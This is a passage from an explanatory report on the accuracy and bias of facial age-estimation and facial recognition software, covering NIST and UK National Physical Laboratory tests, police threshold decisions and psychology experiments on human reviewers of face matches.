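The evidence on skin tone is indirect because NIST doesn't measure it. Hanaoka and colleagues sort people by region of birth instead, partly because estimating skin tone from photographs is unreliable and partly because software may react to many other facial features, such as the jaw or the cheekbones. Their results show large regional differences but don't establish the cause. The worst case in the August 2025 table was an algorithm from Neurotechnology that passed 84% of 17-year-old boys from West Africa at a challenge age of 25, compared with 6% of those from Eastern Europe. The best algorithms had much smaller gaps, and Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that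 the differences were narrowing among new entries.

In the August 2026 round, the leading algorithms tended to overestimate the ages of East Africans, which lets more children through but also means fewer adults are wrongly stopped. Averaged across algorithms, 70% of 24-year-old men from East Africa passed at a challenge age of 25, compared with 51% of 24-year-old women from Eastern Europe.

Error rates also differ by sex. Of the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 results, 30 passed a larger share of girls than of boys aged 14 to 17 at a challenge age of 25. One of Yoti's algorithms passed 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys. Some newer software still has this gap. Shufti's November 2026 entry passed 13.8% of under-18 females and 2.9% of under-18 males in border photographs. Athar and colleagues also found larger errors for women and girls, especially between ages 15 and 20, and suggest that make-up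 and styling may partly explain this.

Error rates differ most when people are grouped by both sex and region. An Innovatrics algorithm passed 4.8% of 17-year-olds averaged over all groups, but 17% of girls from East Africa and none of the boys from Eastern Europe. These samples are small (the 17% could be off by about four points), so the figures are better for spotting a problem than for measuring it exactly. They are also weak evidence about groups not represented in NIST's photographs, such as asylum seekers, whose error rates need to be measured separately.

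Age estimation is less accurate with poor images. One Jumio algorithm had a mean absolute error of 3.4 years for young adults in immigration portraits and 5.6 years in border pictures, and it failed to process 4.3% of the border pictures. Glasses increased the errors of four of the six algorithms in NIST's first round. Distance from the camera also matters because fewer pixels cover a distant face, although some developers have nearly eliminated this effect. Paravision, for example, reduced the gap between its best and worst results across resolutions from 1.0 year to 0.1.

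Image quality also makes vendors' own figures hard to compare with NIST's. Yoti states in a white paper that, on its own selfie images, raising the threshold from 21 to 25 cuts the share of 14-to-17-year-olds who pass from 1.10% to 0.04%. Even the 1.10% rate is lower than what Hanaoka and colleagues measured for girls with an earlier Yoti algorithm at a threshold of 25. Yoti trains mainly on close-cropped selfies and reasonably argues that results are comparable only when the images are similar. Its figures may well be right for its own images, but nobody outside the company can tell from them how the software would perform with a cheap phone in a dark room.

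There are hardly any findings on disability and facial difference. NIST's photographs are labelled with the person's age and sometimes their sex and country of birth, but not with disability. The evaluation therefore cannot show how accurately software estimates the ages of people with a condition that affects growth, a facial palsy or scars from burns. There is reason to expect it to be less accurate for them, since a model learns what ageing looks like from mostly typical faces. The worst errors that Athar and colleagues list on public photographs include estimates for people who look unusual for their age, such as an estimate of 45 for a 95-year-old.

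The Aadhaar test set had only 42 photographs of transgender people, too few for Athar and colleagues to report an error rate. People in groups with so few test photographs, like others who are rare in the training data, need a direct route to a reviewer.

In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested whether children could deliberately fool age-estimation software with simple cosmetic changes. They took photographs of children from three public collections, digitally added one of four changes, and ran the original and altered versions through seven models. The pass mark was 13, a common minimum age on social media. For each model, they counted the children it correctly placed under 13 before the change but not after it.

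This flip rate, averaged over models and collections, ranged from about 3% to 21%, depending on the type of change. It was higher for girls than for boys, and for Indian, Black and Middle Eastern children than for East Asian children. The models differed greatly, and one was hardly affected. Sarridis and colleagues improved the other models by training a small add-on with a few altered photographs, so the weakness is not inherent in the technology.

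The experiment is harsher than real use in some ways. The researchers applied 13 as an exact cut-off, without the safety margin of a challenge age. They simulated the disguises rather than photographing real children wearing them. Sarridis and colleagues point out that a platform may combine the face with other signals, such as account activity, and that nobody yet knows how many of these errors would remain if it did. Reviewing only the people who fail would not help, because a child whose disguise works never reaches the reviewer.

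### Error limits for Meta and in New York

Regulators have begun to limit errors at particular ages instead of requiring a good average. A settlement that Meta reached in August 2026 sets error limits of 3% for ages 13 to 15 and 10% for ages 16 to 17. New York's attorney general proposed similar tiers in September 2025 in rules for the state's law on social media feeds, with the strictest limits for the youngest children. Both schemes allow for software making more mistakes about a 17-year-old than about a 13-year-old. This is more realistic than a single limit, which would be either impossible to meet at 17 or far too lax at 13.

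If Meta's limits refer to the share of minors who pass for adults, they are not especially demanding for good software with a safety margin. With the errors in the worked example, a cut-off of about 21 would meet them. Around 3% of those who have just turned 15 would pass, as would around 10% of those who have just turned 17. With a cut-off of 18, the same software would exceed both limits by a wide margin. Whether a vendor meets the limits therefore depends as much on the cut-off as on the algorithm.

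A vendor can meet Meta's limits on average across an age band while exceeding them at the oldest age in the band, though narrower bands leave less room for this. In NIST's August 2025 results, an older ROC algorithm passed 2.0% of 14-year-olds, 3.7% of 15-year-olds, 6.3% of 16-year-olds and 10.3% of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. With equal numbers at each age, the averages are about 2.9% for ages 14 to 15 and 8.3% for ages 16 to 17. Both averages are within Meta's limits, but the rates at 15 and 17 are above them.

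An average over all 16- and 17-year-olds can also hide poor performance on a particular group. The Innovatrics algorithm passed 17% of 17-year-old girls from East Africa but would still meet the 10% limit, because its average at that age was 4.8%. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to each group separately, and the test would have to include enough people from each group for the results to be reliable.

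The choice of test images matters just as much. A vendor's software could pass with sharp selfies from cooperative users, then fail with the pictures that users really send or with teenagers who are trying to fool it. A limit on how many minors get through doesn't protect adults, because a vendor can meet almost any such limit by raising the cut-off age. Even with a cut-off of 21, the software in the worked example would make about 63% of 20-year-olds prove their age another way.

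## Tests of facial recognition

NIST also tests the software that compares faces. This software rarely fails to recognise someone in a good photograph, but it makes errors much more often when the picture is poor, the database is large or the person is not in the database. Police searches often involve all three conditions.

### What NIST measures

For one-to-one verification, NIST compares algorithms at the same false acceptance rate. Otherwise, a supplier could wrongly reject fewer people by lowering its threshold. ROC (2025), an American supplier, reports results with each threshold set so that one in a million comparisons between different people wrongly passes. The score is the share of pairs of photos of the same person that the software rejects. One test compares visa application photos with photos taken at the border, and another compares new border photos with older ones.

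NIST (2021) divides one-to-many searches into investigation, where a person examines the top candidates whatever their scores, and identification, where the software returns only faces that score above a threshold. An algorithm's error rates in one mode are a poor guide to its error rates in the other.

IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it came first in every type of mugshot search in the August 2026 results, including one of a database of 12 million people. It also reports coming first in searches that used visa and border pictures, with over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry. These are a supplier's claims about its own product, and they are hard to use in planning a review. A 40% cut could take errors from 5% to 3% or from 0.5% to 0.3%, which would leave reviewers with very different workloads.

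### Why good results don't carry over to poor pictures

Blur and low resolution remove the details that distinguish one face from another. A face turned to the side hides some features and changes the apparent shape of others. These problems lower the similarity score between two photos of the same person, sometimes into the range of scores for photos of different people, where no threshold can separate matches from non-matches.

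Even a few unsuitable images can change a test result. In 2021, NIST removed some pictures that had been included in its frontal mugshot tests by mistake. Most were side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts or photographs on the wall behind the subject. After the removal, the measured rate of missed matches fell for every algorithm.

An identity service can ask an applicant to retake a bad selfie, but police usually have to work with whatever footage a shop camera recorded. Russell Webster's *Facial recognition technology in policing* (2026), a summary of a POST briefing, lists old custody photographs and poor CCTV among the images that cause problems. It also reports that the error rate of live facial recognition rose by up to 9.3% outside test conditions. The causes included crowds and partly hidden faces.

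### Why the size of the database matters

A one-to-one check gives the software one chance to confuse two people, while a search gives it a chance with every photograph in the database. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers. A search of 16.5 million photographs for someone who is not among them would put about 16 wrong faces above the threshold:

16,500,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 16.5

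If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is the false match rate per comparison and N is the number of photographs.

| Photographs searched | Average number of wrong faces | Searches with at least one wrong face |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 16,500,000 | 16.5 | almost 100% |

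To keep the last figure down to 1%, the software would have to wrongly match no more than about one pair in 1.6 billion. Real comparisons are not independent, because a database may hold several photographs of the same person or of close relatives. This doesn't change the average of 16.5, but it would concentrate the wrong faces in some searches.

Tests of NEC's live facial recognition software found the same effect. According to the trade publication Computer Weekly, the software falsely matched one person in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000 images, and one in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000. Both results equal one false match per 60 million comparisons. At that rate, about a quarter of searches of a 16.5-million-image database would still return a wrong face.

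### Lists that always contain someone

A search without a similarity threshold returns the closest faces in the database, even if none of them looks much like the person being sought. If the database holds custody photos and a thief has never been in custody, the top result is only the person who looks most like the thief.

Suppose, for example, that an algorithm ranks the right person first in 99.9% of searches in which that person is in the database. If the police run 1,000 searches and the right person is in the database in only 500 of them, the top candidate will be wrong about half the time, even though the algorithm is "99.9% accurate".

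A larger database also makes the reviewer's job harder. The best lookalike among 16 million people will usually resemble the thief more closely than the best among 1,000. A strong resemblance is therefore weaker evidence than if a detective had found the suspect by other means.

### The test of the UK police algorithm

UK police search the Police National Database with an algorithm from Cognitec. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test it. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results for version 5.5, the version in use.

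The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. Researchers photographed them in custody style, with a phone and with an ordinary camera, and the volunteers also took selfies. The database held about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. NPL ran 3,513 searches with the right person in the database and 3,914 with that person absent.

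With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two more. The software could not process the remaining image. These pictures were much better than typical crime footage, with the face in focus and about 200 pixels between the eyes.

The table shows results at four thresholds. Every row after the first gives the share of searches for an absent person that returned at least one false match, grouped by the person in the search image.

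| | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found when present | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False match, everyone | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
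| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches in any group, but it found the right person in only 91.9% of searches. It found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people, so its performance still differed by group at this strict threshold.

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced a false match about 100 times as often as searches for white women. That ratio is uncertain because the rate for white women is close to zero and the test included only 60 Black women, whose 9.9% false match rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces the ratio to about five but widens the gap between the two rates from 10 percentage points to 57. The gap is more useful than the ratio for estimating how many people a lower threshold would harm.

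A false match can make a suspect of anyone whose custody photograph is in the database. The people falsely matched are usually of the same ethnic group and sex as the person in the search image. NPL calculated that the mix of people the police search for can affect who appears on candidate lists more than the algorithm's bias does.

The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test one and has a different mix of people. If its 19 million photographs followed the arrest figures that NPL cites, it would hold about 190,000 pictures of Black women and 13 million of white men, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. White men would then have far more potential lookalikes. The results are good evidence that the algorithm treats the groups differently when their numbers are equal, but the gap in real searches could be much smaller or larger.

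### Raising and then lowering the threshold

Police leaders learned of the bias long before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, based on internal documents, that an NPL review alerted them in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

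Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* gives a slightly different timeline from a later report by the police inspectorate. In that account, the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month. The stricter setting didn't last long in either account.

The higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced potential matches from 56% to 14%. The forces' complaint was reasonable if many of the lost matches were correct, but if most were lookalikes, the police lost little and had fewer false matches to check.

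In the NPL test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of correct matches, whereas the police lost three-quarters of their searches with leads. Many of the lost leads may therefore have been false. But real footage is lower in quality than the test images, so correct matches also score lower, and a strict threshold could have removed many of them too. The percentages count all potential matches, correct or not, so they can't show how many of the lost leads were false.

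Before reversing the change, the police could have taken solved cases where other evidence had identified the offender, rerun the searches at both thresholds, and counted the correct and false matches lost. They could then have weighed missed suspects against innocent people put forward, as the referral rule requires.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold they now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test states that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. NPL measured this rate at 97.4% with a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% with 0.80. The police therefore probably use a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the large differences between groups appear.

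The data protection regulator, the ICO, also found out about the bias late. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, the deputy commissioner said the ICO had heard about it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### Whether operators catch the false matches

The Home Office's main reply is that the usual checks by an operator and an investigating officer, together with corroboration, reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. It adds that these safeguards were in place before the test, and that the police have since reissued their training and guidance.

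A false match may do no harm if an operator rejects it. However, NPL ran the searches in batches without operators and stated that operators' ability to reduce bias was "beyond the scope of this evaluation". The test therefore measured how many false matches operators would receive, but not how many they would reject.

Even good operators would not necessarily remove the bias. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for Black men, none of whom are in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, about 99 of the searches for women and four of those for men would return a false match. If operators rejected 95% of false matches in both groups, about five would remain for women and 0.2 for men. There would be far fewer errors, but searches for women would still be about 25 times as likely to end in a false match. To close the gap, operators would have to be much better at rejecting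 false matches of Black women than of Black men.

The police could measure operators' accuracy by adding test searches for known volunteers, many of them absent from the database, to the operators' ordinary work. The number of wrongful arrests is a poor measure because an innocent person may be investigated and cleared without being arrested.

People can also improve a search before it produces any result. For 28 images with odd results, NPL's testers could mark the position of the eyes by hand and run the search again. In some of these images the software had failed to find the eyes, and in others it had picked up a small face in the background. An operator who notices such a problem can prevent an error rather than having to spot it in the candidate list.

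### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has chosen an Idemia algorithm for a new national system. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes a test of it with the same volunteers and nearly the same database. The algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches.

Idemia's scores for correct matches and strangers did not overlap. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981, and the highest for a stranger was 3,051, on a different scale from Cognitec's. With any threshold between these two scores, the software found everyone who was present and returned no false matches, so there was no difference between groups.

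Differences appeared at lower thresholds. The table compares the false match rates of the two algorithms at settings with roughly similar overall rates.

| Searches for an absent person | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 | Idemia at 2,010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
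| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% | 3.8% |

At these two settings, NPL found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups for Idemia. But at 2,010, people under 42 had significantly more false matches than older people. At a very high threshold of 7,727, the software found 95% of Black men but only 90% of Black women.

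Idemia's algorithm is clearly better on these images, but a perfect score in this test doesn't guarantee one in police work. A search of 19 million photographs would probably find strangers who score above 3,051, and some correct matches from blurred footage would score below 3,981. The gap between the two ranges of scores could then disappear, and the police would again have to choose which errors to accept. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office promises to choose the settings using NPL's results and other evidence, and to monitor accuracy and fairness in use.

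Cognitec says its newer versions are more accurate and much less biased, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The old algorithm was still awaiting replacement in August 2026, and in November the campaign group Big Brother Watch said the police were still using it at biased settings.

### Errors per scan and errors per alert

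The same number of errors can give a low or high error rate, depending on the total it is divided by. Police in Western Australia tested live facial recognition from June to October 2026. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports the force's figures for the first three months, and the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final totals.

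| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of scans | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The police publish false alerts as a share of scans, and readers can calculate false alerts as a share of all alerts from the same figures. Both rates are correct, but the second is the relevant one for human review. Someone walking past the camera had about a one in 153,000 chance of wrongly triggering an alert, while an officer who received an alert had about a one in 32 chance of looking at the wrong person.

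The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many wanted people walk past the cameras. According to POST, 10 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were false (0.5% of alerts and 0.0003% of scans). The Australian error rate was about twice as high per scan but six times as high per alert. London's cameras produced roughly three times as many alerts per face scanned, nearly all correct, so false alerts made up a smaller share.

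Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes that police report errors per scan and per alert, along with what happened to the people wrongly flagged. This is more useful than the measure suggested by Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, who argues in Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) that the true error rate will be known only when the 122 people arrested have been to court. A court may acquit someone the software identified correctly, so the conviction rate doesn't measure the software's accuracy.

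Western Australia's police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that nobody was arrested because of the nine wrong alerts and that each led to a conversation with the person. The force's policy is that officers check every alert before acting. If both statements are right, officers compared the pictures for all nine alerts, still approached the wrong person each time, and discovered the mistake only when they talked. The conversations gave officers information that wasn't in the photographs, but they also meant stopping innocent people.

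None of these figures measures how many people on the alert list walked past unnoticed. The force describes its threshold as conservative, and a conservative threshold makes such misses more likely.

### Merged and generated faces

Most recognition tests compare ordinary photographs of real people. Remote identity checks must also handle deliberately deceptive images. A merged-identity photograph combines two people's faces and resembles both. If one of them obtains a genuine passport with such a photograph, the other may be able to use the passport too. A stricter threshold may stop some of these attempts, but, as usual, it also falsely rejects more legitimate users.

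AI-generated faces can pass a facial comparison even when it works as intended. If the portrait on a forged document and the face in the selfie video show the same invented person, they can match perfectly. A generated video can also imitate a real person whose document has been stolen. A low false acceptance rate for pairs of strangers doesn't protect against either kind of fraud.

A reviewer who sees only the same images as the software may be fooled too. Reviewers are more useful if they can get evidence that the applicant did not supply. For a suspected merged photograph, a reviewer could ask the passport office for the holder's earlier portrait, which should resemble only one of the two people in the merged image. For a suspected generated face, the reviewer could check whether the issuer has a record of the document with the same portrait, or ask the applicant to come to an office.

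## Experiments on human reviewers

Tests of algorithms do not measure how well people check the results. Psychologists have measured how often people misjudge faces on their own, and how their answers change when they see the software's. Most people judge strangers' faces poorly, and they do worse when the software gives them a wrong answer.

### Comparing a stranger with a photograph

Trained staff can make mistakes when matching strangers to passport photographs, even though people easily recognise their friends in poor ones. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. Students came up to their desks one at a time, and the officers had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed the student or a lookalike. They accepted 14% of the photographs of lookalikes and rejected 6% of the photographs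 of the students, the same rates as the reviewers in the earlier example of a million applicants.

Real impostors would probably get through more often. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to pick each lookalike from just 17 people of the same sex. Someone who buys a stolen passport can look for one whose holder resembles him.

People still made errors when they had more time. Two years later, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs, including some from real passports and driving licences, at their own pace. Together, the two groups correctly judged 71% of the pairs that showed the same person and 89% of those that showed different people. The officers took much longer than the students but were not significantly more accurate overall. On a standard face-matching test, the officers scored 79%, compared with 81% for the general public.

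The officers had done the job for more than eight years on average, but those with long service were no more accurate than recent recruits in any of the three tests. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely learn whether a decision was right, so they have little chance to improve. Papesh tested over 800 notaries, who routinely check identity documents, and found that the task remains difficult even after years of practice (*Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*).

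Individual scores varied widely around these averages. Some of the Sydney officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would score 50%.

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, looked for people who are better at comparing faces. The participants included forensic examiners, who make slow, detailed comparisons that may end up in court; forensic reviewers, who make quicker ones to generate leads; and super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. Everyone rated the same 20 pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale from −3 (strong support for "different people") to +3 (strong support for "the same person").

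The score in the table is the chance that someone gives a higher rating to a random same-person pair than to a random different-person pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

| Who or what judged the pairs | Number tested | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Forensic reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
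| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 1 | 0.76 |
| First algorithm from 2017 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Second algorithm from 2017 | 1 | 0.96 |

The students did the test in one sitting, while everyone else had three months and could use software tools. Extra time can't explain all of the face specialists' advantage, because the fingerprint examiners had three months too. The researchers chose pairs that had fooled people or older algorithms, so all the groups would do better on ordinary passport photographs.

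In 2017, the best algorithm beat 73% of the face specialists. Each specialist group included at least one person who scored below the typical student, so a job title doesn't guarantee that a particular reviewer performs well.

Examiners gave the highest "same person" rating to only 0.9% of the pairs that showed different people. Super-recognisers were about as reliable when they were sure of a match, but were more often wrong when they were sure that two photographs showed different people. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that super-recognisers' ratings cluster near the confident ends of the scale, while examiners use all of it. An organisation that acts only on "certain" matches will therefore get different results from the two groups, even if the groups are equally accurate overall.

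### Why reviewers miss rare impostors

The Sydney officers saw a wrong photograph about half the time, but impostors are rare in real work. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that one in 400 passport applications is fraudulent.

Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, tested whether people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. Volunteers compared recent photographs with student ID pictures up to seven years old. Each person judged more than 200 pairs, and either half or a tenth of the pairs showed two different people. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), volunteers missed 25% of the mismatches when they were common and nearly 50% when they were rare. Medical Xpress (2014) reports about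 20% for common mismatches.

One reason is that passing nearly everyone is a good way to be right most of the time. If one applicant in 400 is an impostor, a reviewer who never looks at the photographs and passes everyone is right 99.75% of the time. A reviewer who does look, and who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, should report an impostor only when:

(chance of seeing this much difference if the person is an impostor) ÷ (chance of seeing it if the person is genuine) > (number of genuine people) ÷ (number of impostors)

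When half of the people are impostors, the right-hand side is 1, so the reviewer can choose whichever explanation fits better. It rises to 9 when a tenth are impostors and to 399 when one in 400 is, and two photographs of strangers rarely look different enough to meet that last threshold.

Suppose a reviewer misjudges a quarter of genuine pairs and a quarter of impostor pairs when the two are equally common, and the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for each. If she adjusts perfectly to a queue with 10% impostors, she will wrongly reject only about 1% of genuine people but miss about 83% of impostors. Papesh and Goldinger's volunteers missed nearly half, so they adjusted less than this.

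This incentive might change if reviewers are told how serious each kind of mistake is, but not if they are just told to concentrate. Suppose genuine people outnumber impostors nine to one, and a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection. The two factors cancel out, so a reviewer should demand no more evidence before rejecting someone than if half the people were impostors and both mistakes were equally bad.

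The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) lists two studies in which people caught rare mismatches about as well as common ones. In several others, people demanded more evidence when mismatches were rare, as the calculation predicts. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) found that security professionals, as well as students, miss rare fake IDs.

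*You shall not pass* (2020) reports that people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was less common, matching or mismatched, even when it made up 20% of the total. False alerts are rare at the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras, so officers checking the alerts may be more likely to misjudge an innocent passer-by than a true match.

Referral reduces the problem because the software concentrates the impostors in the reviewers' queue. In the example of a million applicants, 8.3% of the flagged people are impostors, which is close to the 10% in Papesh and Goldinger's experiment. Impostors may still be rare enough at that rate for reviewers to miss more of them. If rarity raised the reviewers' false acceptance rate from 14% to 28%, the total number of impostors who got through would rise from 226 to 352.

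### Judging ages and spotting generated faces

People are also poor judges of age. Clifford, Watson and White (2018), in *Two sources of bias explain errors in facial age estimation*, asked 84 people to estimate ages from a collection of 3,948 passport photographs. Their average error was about 8 years, compared with 2.3 years for the best algorithm on NIST's visa photographs. The two sets of photographs differ, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

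Most of the predictable error came from the order of the photographs. Volunteers' estimates moved toward the age of the face they had just seen, so a 17-year-old would tend to look older after a 50-year-old than after a 14-year-old. A reviewer checking a queue of selfies could therefore estimate different ages for the same teenager on different days. Two reviewers who see the queue in different orders would at least not share this error.

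The volunteers also tended to judge young faces too old and old faces too young. *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* (2026) puts the overestimate for young adults at about four years. If the same applies to a 17-year-old, a typical reviewer would think she was 21 and let her buy alcohol in Britain, so reviewers who judge by eye need a challenge age as much as the software does.

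In *Your ID, please* (2022), 68 people estimated the ages of women who were 18 to 21. On average, 78% guessed more than a year too old, and 12% guessed within a year of the true age. More people overestimated when the women wore make-up or a face mask.

Human reviewers and age-estimation software share some biases. People overestimate the ages of smiling faces and are less accurate with older faces. Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, compared people with a large sample of the leading AI systems of the time and found that the systems showed the same biases more strongly. Algorithms have become more accurate since then, but a reviewer looking at the same smiling selfie may still make the same mistake as the software.

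Generated faces are a newer problem. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested 283 super-recognisers and 381 people with ordinary ability, and found that the super-recognisers were better at telling generated faces from real ones. They also devised training that points out flaws in the images, but earlier programmes of this kind had mixed results, and such training can go out of date when a new generator stops producing the flaws.

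Knowing what a person looks like may not help a reviewer spot an AI-generated image of them. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) tested images of celebrities made with ChatGPT and DALL·E. The conditions favoured the viewers, who saw the pictures at a reasonable size and could not take part on a phone. However, the generator was probably trained on many photographs of each celebrity, so it might produce less convincing images of an ordinary applicant.

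*Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026) describes current automatic detectors as too inaccurate to separate real content from fake.

### Choosing from a candidate list

In the second Australian study, participants checked the results of one-to-many searches for applicants who already held a passport under another name. White and colleagues ran real passport photographs against a database of more than a million images, using software from Cognitec, the UK police's supplier. For each photograph, the software returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that the applicant was not in the list.

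Students and members of the public were right on 47.6% of the lists. Passport staff who used the software at work were right on 48.1%, and seven specialist examiners on 69.1%. Individual scores among passport staff and examiners ranged from 20% to 85%, and years of service again made no difference.

The two photographs of each adult were taken nearly ten years apart on average, so participants had to allow for ageing as well as the close lookalikes that a large database contains. In an earlier experiment with no time limit, 36 students had similar results, answering correctly 45% of the time for adults and 39% for children, whose faces change faster.

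The examiners did better because they picked the wrong person less often. When the applicant was in the list, they were as likely as everyone else to say that nobody matched. Avoiding wrong picks is the more useful skill for a police force worried about wrongful arrests, but a passport office trying to catch fraud would also want examiners to miss fewer matches.

White and colleagues concluded that human errors could halve the accuracy of the whole system. That estimate may not hold today, because the researchers shuffled the eight faces so that participants didn't know which one the software had ranked first. With the newer Cognitec algorithm in the National Physical Laboratory's test, an operator who always chose the top-ranked face would have been right in nearly every search for someone in the database.

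The same habit would cause serious errors when the right person is not on the list. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment with fingerprint examiners, who also work from ranked lists. The researchers shuffled the order without telling the examiners, who spent more time on whichever print was listed first. A ranking can therefore influence an expert's work even when it carries no information.

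### How the software's answer changes the reviewer's

At an airport passport gate, the software makes a decision and an operator watches for mistakes. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) imitated this with 210 pairs of photographs, of which 15 showed different people. Each pair had a label that read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for 20%.

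Thirty students in the first experiment were told to ignore the labels. Another 30 in the second experiment were told that most labels were right but that they should check each pair carefully. The table shows how often they gave the correct answer.

| Instruction and type of pair | Label right | Label unresolved | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the label, same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
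| Ignore the label, different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the label, same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the label, different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The students couldn't fully ignore the software's labels, and they did worse when they were checking them. Students who were checking the software's work caught less than half of the impostors it had wrongly accepted. When the software gave no answer, they caught 69% of impostors.

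In a third experiment, the students first judged 140 pairs that all had correct labels, and were told whether their answers were right for half of them, so they learned to trust the labels. When wrong labels then appeared, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower than with correct labels for same-person pairs, and 39 points lower for different-person pairs. The second figure is uncertain because each student saw only one different-person pair with a wrong label. The drop in accuracy is still worrying because real software is right far more often than these labels were, so operators have even more reason to trust it.

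Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied how the labels affect people's judgement. They showed 12 pairs of faces to 376 volunteers from the public and excluded 33 who failed a simple check with celebrity faces. Some volunteers saw no labels, while others saw labels that supposedly came from a computer or another person. Everyone rated how certain they were on a seven-point scale.

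Howard and colleagues found that the labels changed how similar two faces had to look before people would call them a match. The labels moved people's ratings by a full step, which is the difference between "not sure" and "somewhat certain this is the same person". People were still just as good at telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs, which suggests that the labels did not distract them from the faces.

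Labels from a person had the same effect as labels from a computer, even though the volunteers said they trusted people less. So if an organisation asks a second employee to confirm the first one's decision, and the second can see that decision, the two opinions are not independent.

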